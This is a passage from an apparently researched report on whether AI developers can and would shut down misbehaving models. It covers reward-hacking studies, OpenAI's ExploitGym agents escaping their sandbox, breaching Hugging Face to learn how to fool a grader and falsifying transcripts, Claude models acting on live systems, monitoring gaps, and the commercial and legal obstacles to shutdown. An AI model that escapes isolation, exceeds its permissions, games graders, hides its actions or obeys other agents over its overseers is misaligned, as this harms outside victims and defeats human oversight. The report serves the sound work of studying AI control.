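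A goal acquired through reinforcement learning may also be harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of fine-tuning bring out a character only shallowly, while reinforcement learning can entrench it. After training on bad medical advice, a model that had not been through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general measure of good behaviour, while the model trained in beneficial traits through reinforcement learning lost only 0.08. The comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits or the large amount of reinforcement learning made the difference. If it was the reinforcement learning, a bad tendency could become equally hard to remove, and 120 good examples might achieve very little.

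*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of its 12 models, with the problem concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters, so a defence shown to work at 7 billion parameters has not been tested on the hardest cases. Betley and colleagues also describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Such misbehaviour, like recommending crime to a bored user, is easy to see, but a model with a stable goal might behave well in every conversation researchers use to measure a repair.

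Experiments in which a model learns to cheat on its training exercises, as Hacker-Opus did, are closer to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), similar training produced broad misalignment. Telling the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests prevented the misalignment from spreading, although the model still cheated. The researchers also trained a model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described cheating in those terms, even under hostile questioning, but it still became broadly misaligned.

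## Incidents in which models left their test environments

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and, without being asked to, broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They chose the target themselves and got past defences that two companies were relying on, whereas Palisade's agents had attacked a deliberately weakened machine that the researchers picked.

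Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16. The company knew by then that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the agents were its own, and it published two fuller accounts on August 26. The AI Kill Switch Act also reached Congress in July.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an internal research model of similar size that it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Both models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, so OpenAI could measure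 their full hacking ability.

Some of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to turn to forbidden methods.

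The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that could reach the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to send requests to the outside world. They also used Artifactory to post messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

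Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

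### What the agents reached and why

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset. The next day agents used tokens like these, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to run commands on its servers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from controlling a single worker process to having administrator-level access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers, collected passwords for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

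The agents could have done far more damage with this access than they did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that lists only five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently related to the benchmark or a similar one. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site. If the agents had altered them, people around the world might have downloaded the altered versions.

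In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks and the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

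OpenAI's first statement also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, but its August account said that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access for the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Nothing suggests that the agents valued access for its own sake. As in Russell's coffee example, an ordinary assignment was enough to make control over other systems useful.

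Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents but, by its own account, had not made them careful enough about whose instructions they accepted.

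### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this behaviour. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and removed the shared password the agents had been exploiting. This also erased the message board, whose significance the people leading the response did not yet understand.

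OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By six minutes past midnight UTC, agents had reached the internet again.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The language models it uses to sort through security alerts helped it spot the intrusion, which took place largely over a weekend. The last action its investigators recovered was on July 13 at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after one of its servers first leaked secret information. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

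Most of the attacking agents had stopped by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The biggest reduction in the attack may therefore not have resulted from anyone's decision to stop it.

OpenAI's own response began with an alert on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. Mandiant's median time to detect human intruders is 14 days, so OpenAI was not unusually slow, but the agents were running on its own computers and had sent tens of thousands of messages through its package store. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's network, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day.

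Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service and took control of a machine that ran part of OpenAI's research network. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model. They regained administrator access to Artifactory with keys and code that the earlier agents had left there, so shutting down the first model would not have prevented this.

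Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines without an outside company blocking their requests.

### What became of the research model

OpenAI first removed what the agents had built. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it.

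On July 29, six days after staff had reported that everything in the family was off, OpenAI found one more checkpoint (a version saved during training) still in use with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI owned the models, controlled the machines and had every reason to be thorough, but did not have a complete list of what was running. A full halt would be even harder for a company whose models run in several partners' data centres.

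OpenAI kept the model's weights but encrypted them, moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model during their investigation, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI can still restart the model, and it has said it will decide case by case which work to resume with the models it stopped.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub, and that OpenAI paused it. OpenAI had described this case the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

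### Claude on the open internet

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. TechSpot adds that they involved six runs and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was found later.

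In the first three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into another machine on the network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the test environment, which belonged to Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, connected to the internet, so Claude didn't have to defeat any isolation to get out.

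These cases are harder to interpret than OpenAI's, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has some reason to treat any server it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Their belief that nothing was real seems to have made them behave worse. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

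Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did, so this rate is not the chance that Claude would break into a real company if it had the opportunity. The rate among runs that reached outside systems could be far higher.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they had done. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsified entries they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people. A technique that fools a grader could also mislead a human who relies on the same transcript.

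In August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. The researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and, as in the other tests, it ran without its hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute said it had found no real-world harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because the model misused internet access it had been given.

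### Agents got out, but their weights apparently did not

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude in Anthropic's four cases | Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Defeated | Misconfigured | Internet access deliberately allowed |
| Aim | Cheating on the assigned test, and for some agents gaining access for the group | Completing the assigned exercise | Anthropic had not yet assessed this in September |
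| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, during the attack | Anthropic, in records of past runs | The UK institute |
| Weights taken | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Still running after the stop | A related checkpoint, found six days later | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

A model can act outside its test environment without moving to another computer. In OpenAI's case, the sandbox was a separate computer that carried out the actions the model chose, while the model itself ran on OpenAI's accelerators. The agents' commands reached Hugging Face, but the weights did not have to leave OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI could therefore stop all of the agents by halting inference. The control program they had installed on Hugging Face's servers, which checked for commands every five seconds, would then have received no new ones.

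OpenAI describes in detail what the agents took and does not list model weights. But it doesn't explicitly rule out that they took weights, or say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to them. The largest file whose size it gives is a 731 MB dataset, less than a two-thousandth the size of Kimi K3, and the agents were bringing it into OpenAI's network. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape a sandbox and go unnoticed for days, but it doesn't show much about whether they could copy a model like the one they were running on.

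The attack also shows that several companies may have to act to remove agents that are working from more than one company's systems. The agents had taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face could block them from its own servers but had to ask Modal to shut them out of the application. OpenAI, the only company that could stop the model, didn't yet know that its agents were involved.

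### An alert, then a pause

OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping a model. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page security staff and researchers at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

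The new rule's important change is that uncertainty about an alert is a reason to pause a test, which can continue only if there is proof that nothing is wrong. On June 27, by contrast, the staff identified real misbehaviour and decided to let the test continue. If OpenAI had followed such a rule on July 19 and met both 30-minute targets, the tests would have stopped by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents read the 956 secrets.

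But agents can do a lot in half an hour. On July 11 they uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 they were sharing live passwords from its production systems. The rule also depends on people responding to the alert and being willing to interrupt expensive research. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Fully automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but false alarms would also stop legitimate work.

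OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is a weak test of how the monitors would handle something new, because OpenAI made the estimate after it had studied the incident and used what it learned to make its monitoring methods better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

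OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about testing, where the incident happened. Companies test their newest models before adding the usual protections, and some tests require turning protections off.

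### Evidence from companies about themselves

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models were involved, and those companies decide which records to search and what to publish. Anthropic searched for incidents only after a competitor had disclosed one. It found three but missed a fourth that had taken place months earlier. A developer may have no incidents to report because it never searched its old test runs, so the number of known cases partly depends on how hard companies have looked.

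The Hugging Face case is better documented than most because Hugging Face, the victim, is a separate company and published its own account first. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and its account agrees with OpenAI's on the main events. OpenAI also gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand full transcripts and free use of its models for the analysis, but did not otherwise pay them. Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

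OpenAI chose the dates that investigation covered, which excluded both the first signs of trouble in May and the attack on its own network in July. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to summarise them. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that concern about discouraging future cooperation affected some wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

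Anthropic has agreed to a somewhat wider outside investigation by METR. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation could help show whether the known cases were isolated or part of a pattern, a question the Hugging Face investigation did not cover.

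## Real shutdowns and what they cost the companies

The research model that OpenAI halted in July 2026 had no customers. Withdrawing a commercial model, by contrast, cuts off people who pay for it and may have built their work around it. A month earlier, Anthropic withdrew its two newest commercial models at a few hours' notice because the US government forced it to.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

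Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of organisations that protect important software.

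Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that night. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived.

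The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right wording, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

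Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". By that standard, it said, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

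If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal achieved little, because other models with the same ability stayed on sale. But the government had some reason to worry that wider bypasses would follow. Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief early test, toward a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The company had also spent months warning about models of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) describes Anthropic's refusal in April to release an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to the public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had written the government's legal case by describing its product as a weapon.

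Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests from the administration to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any time but did so only under a legal order. But it didn't believe the model was dangerous, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do with a model it did consider dangerous.

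### Customers and the terms of return

Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after it became available to them. On June 12, GitHub suspended the model throughout its Copilot coding assistant but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's other models kept working elsewhere too. The disruption would have been greatest for businesses that had already given Fable 5 long tasks that an older model might not finish.

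The research firm Gartner advised such businesses not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to older models. It recommended that they choose a replacement model for each task and avoid making their most important work dependent on any single model or supplier. If businesses follow this advice, a future shutdown will cost them less, and they will have less reason to oppose it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove says there were over 100, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1 and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

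According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to tell the government about any malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help work out standards for later models. It also promised government testers early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power.

The repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. So customers got back a somewhat less useful model, although the government had complained about a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed only routine defensive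 work.

The suspension did not obviously reduce Anthropic's revenue, which more than doubled in the quarter that included it, but it did add to the risk for investors. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a single forecaster, but they suggest that the possibility of another government suspension was a greater risk to investors than the loss of one model for 18 days.

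### Why this shutdown was easy

The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it quickly by no longer sending it requests. A language model computes nothing between requests, so an agent cut off halfway through a task gets no further turn in which to object or look for a way around the decision. In Palisade's shutdown tests, by contrast, the model received a warning and could act on it.

Nobody has reported that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 resisted shutdown, or that a copy kept running outside Anthropic's control. This is weak evidence about how a model with a misaligned goal would behave, since neither model seems to have had a chance to resist. The government was concerned about people misusing Fable 5, not about the model acting on its own.

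The case is even weaker evidence about a full halt, because the order allowed Anthropic to keep the weights and its American staff to keep using the model. Cutting off customers' access to a model is much simpler than finding every internal process that uses it, as OpenAI's forgotten checkpoint showed.

An older model, Opus 4.8, was also available as a replacement. Anthropic had built Fable 5 so that Opus 4.8 would answer some requests, and customers had been using the older model before Fable 5 came out. If the problem had affected every recent Claude model, perhaps because they all shared a flawed stage of training, Anthropic would have had no such substitute.

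### GPT-4o and other rollbacks

Customers had far longer to become attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they saw it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and they had it back within a week.

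OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it considered the model dangerous, so it could easily give in to the protests. The episode still supports Oliver Sourbut's prediction that users' emotional attachment would be an obstacle to shutdown. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. This second removal was easier partly because nearly everyone had already moved to newer models. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

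An earlier rollback of GPT-4o did concern safety. An update in April 2025 made the model so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after releasing the update. It later said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update after trials showed users liked it.

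In July 2025 xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from posting text replies on the social network X after it praised Hitler. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day, and restored Grok's replies after changing the software and instructions behind them. Second Thoughts' essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes an older case, in which Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its release in 2016 because people on Twitter had taught it to write offensive posts. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while testing it.

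In all of these cases the fault was public and embarrassing, and the company either could restore an earlier version or was running a chatbot that few people depended on. A company would face a harder choice if the warning signs appeared only in internal tests of its best-selling model.

### The case that a company would not stop

The Second Thoughts essay argues that people would hesitate to shut down a dangerous AI even if the off-switch worked perfectly. Shareholders, employees and customers would each lose something definite, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster that might never have happened would be spread across everyone. A successful shutdown also leaves no proof that it was necessary. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold was dangerous, and critics could have called the delay a waste.

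Uncertain evidence makes it easy to wait. In 2022, NASA managers left the Artemis I rocket on the launch pad, hoping a storm would weaken, because moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast was clear, it was too late to move it. A company deciding whether to shut down an AI model could similarly use each new test result to justify another day's investigation, until someone has to decide in a hurry. OpenAI's staff chose to wait on June 27, when they let the hacking test continue despite a security alert.

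The essay's main example is Altman's firing. OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove him, but pressure from employees and others brought him back within days. Senior employees had been about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure threatened the sale. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that a shutdown would hold if the people ordering it could explain why, because people at first assumed that the board had a good reason and turned against it only when none appeared. This is a fair objection if the evidence would convince outsiders, but early signs of a misaligned goal may not.

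Anthropic's finances show what would be at stake. The company published them when it applied to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, give the following figures:

| Anthropic's finances in 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June | $11.56 billion |
| Revenue, July to September | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result, April to June | $974 million profit |
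| Operating result, July to September | $567 million loss |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 30 | $131.7 billion |
| Spending commitments, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Customers that spent at least $1 million in the past year | More than 1,900 |

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes much of this to accounting adjustments. The instruments Anthropic had used to raise money became more valuable as the company did, and that increase counts as a loss. The operating result is a better measure of whether the business covers its costs.

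Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion over 92 days is about $184 million a day, so switching off every Claude model for 30 days would cost it about $5.5 billion in sales. Its computing bills would mostly continue. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many costs are fixed. Slower growth than expected could put the company in default on its financing agreements.

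The company's interest in stopping a model can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that stopping costs the company *C*, and that continuing carries a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost the company *L* and other people *S*. Stopping benefits the company if *pL* is greater than *C*, and society as a whole if *p*(*L* + *S*) is greater than *C*. If *C* is the $5.5 billion cost of a 30-day stop and *L* is $1 trillion, roughly the company's entire value, stopping benefits shareholders only if the chance of disaster is above 0.55 per cent. If the disaster would also do $9 trillion of damage to others, stopping benefits society if the chance is above 0.055 per cent. Between these two thresholds, a company that considered only its shareholders would keep the model running.

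Nobody can estimate the chance of disaster accurately enough to say whether it is above or below 0.55 per cent, so the people deciding could easily believe whichever suited them. A narrower response, such as withdrawing one model and replacing it with an older one, would cost much less than $5.5 billion, unless customers left for a competitor and didn't come back.

Competition can quickly change a company's plans. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge separately for it because the company was short of computing power, but it changed its mind in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz sees the same pressure in the prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

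Developers also depend on their own models. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff heavily used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to sell. A full halt would therefore slow the company's engineers, possibly including those investigating the problem that prompted it.

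Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 in August fits this argument to some extent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded in its tests, most of them by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Four days later, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it concluded that the most capable models did not need to be paused as long as the company followed the safeguards in the report. The institute had tested Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, so Anthropic may have judged correctly. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it would have borne the cost of stopping.

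### Why a company might stop anyway

A developer can be sued for the damage its model does. Anthropic's prospectus lists this among its risks. It also mentions models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If such a model then hurt somebody, the company could hardly argue that it had not considered the possibility. Several families have already sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to their relatives' suicides. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said that AI companies would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for damage by unsafe models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

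Lawsuits discourage moderate harms better than extreme ones. In the calculation above, a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $9 trillion of damage to other people. Once the damage exceeds the company's worth, a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing more. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which might be difficult if the model had spread to other computers.

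Reputation has a similar weakness as an incentive for caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Every company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful alone, because it would still suffer from someone else's accident.

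A developer's most direct incentive to shut down a dangerous model may be that the model usually runs on the developer's own computers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network as well as Hugging Face. A company in that position has to stop the model to protect itself, whatever it thinks about the risk to others.

Anthropic could also afford to stop for some time. Its costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so the cash and investments it held in June would cover more than seven such quarters without revenue. Costs will rise as its computing commitments fall due, and lenders might not wait that long, but a 30-day halt would not bankrupt the company. Outside shareholders couldn't easily prevent a halt, because the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters.

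Companies have accepted delays. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within its instructions. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

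Inc. Russia describes a more lasting change at OpenAI, a system called Control Room that tracks the computing jobs its models run internally and can stop them quickly. The system should make staff less likely to miss a running checkpoint, and it lets them stop one job without halting everything. Because stopping one job disrupts less work, staff can justify it with weaker evidence.

These delays cost money, but none of them took away a product that customers were already using. Some were also short. On September 1, weeks after pausing some of its work on Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. The company said it would soon release Astra broadly anyway, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes this decision as part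 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to reassure both governments and investors. Restricting access may have been sensible for a model that people could misuse, but it would not be enough for a model with a misaligned goal, which could do harm without a malicious user.

### Staff who think their own models are unsafe

Many of the people who work most closely with the newest models doubt that their employers can control these models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main technical worries are that models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat and get around restrictions, and that the strongest internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations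 designed to satisfy their monitors.

Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* gives the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. Anthropic's first point is correct, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is also a reason not to rely on withholding models from release, which costs a company less than any other form of restraint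 except delay.

Outsiders can't check how serious the problem is, because the models are secret and the sources anonymous. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. But their concerns match what the companies have published about models that cheat in training and write less informative reasoning. Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price for the first time on the morning the report appeared. One day's trading doesn't show why, but a public company has to consider how investors will react both to a dangerous model and to news that it has stopped one.

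On July 28, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter addresses competition between companies, because a company doesn't lose customers to rivals that slow down with it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed that the largest developers agree on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require extra safeguards. The developers have made no binding agreement.

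Such an agreement might be illegal, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, according to the Associated Press, alleging that these public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let the companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

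The lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing a joint pause, even if the subscribers eventually lose. It doesn't prevent a company from stopping its own model, because a decision made alone involves no agreement.

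## Who can order a shutdown under laws and company policies

A company may refuse to shut down a model that earns it money, so it matters whether anyone else can force a shutdown. Congress has passed no law specifically for this. When the Commerce Department wanted to block foreigners from using two Claude models in June 2026, it used export controls. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses such blunt tools because it has no standard process for evaluating a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies. Several bills would create such a process, and the best known is the AI Kill Switch Act.

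### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

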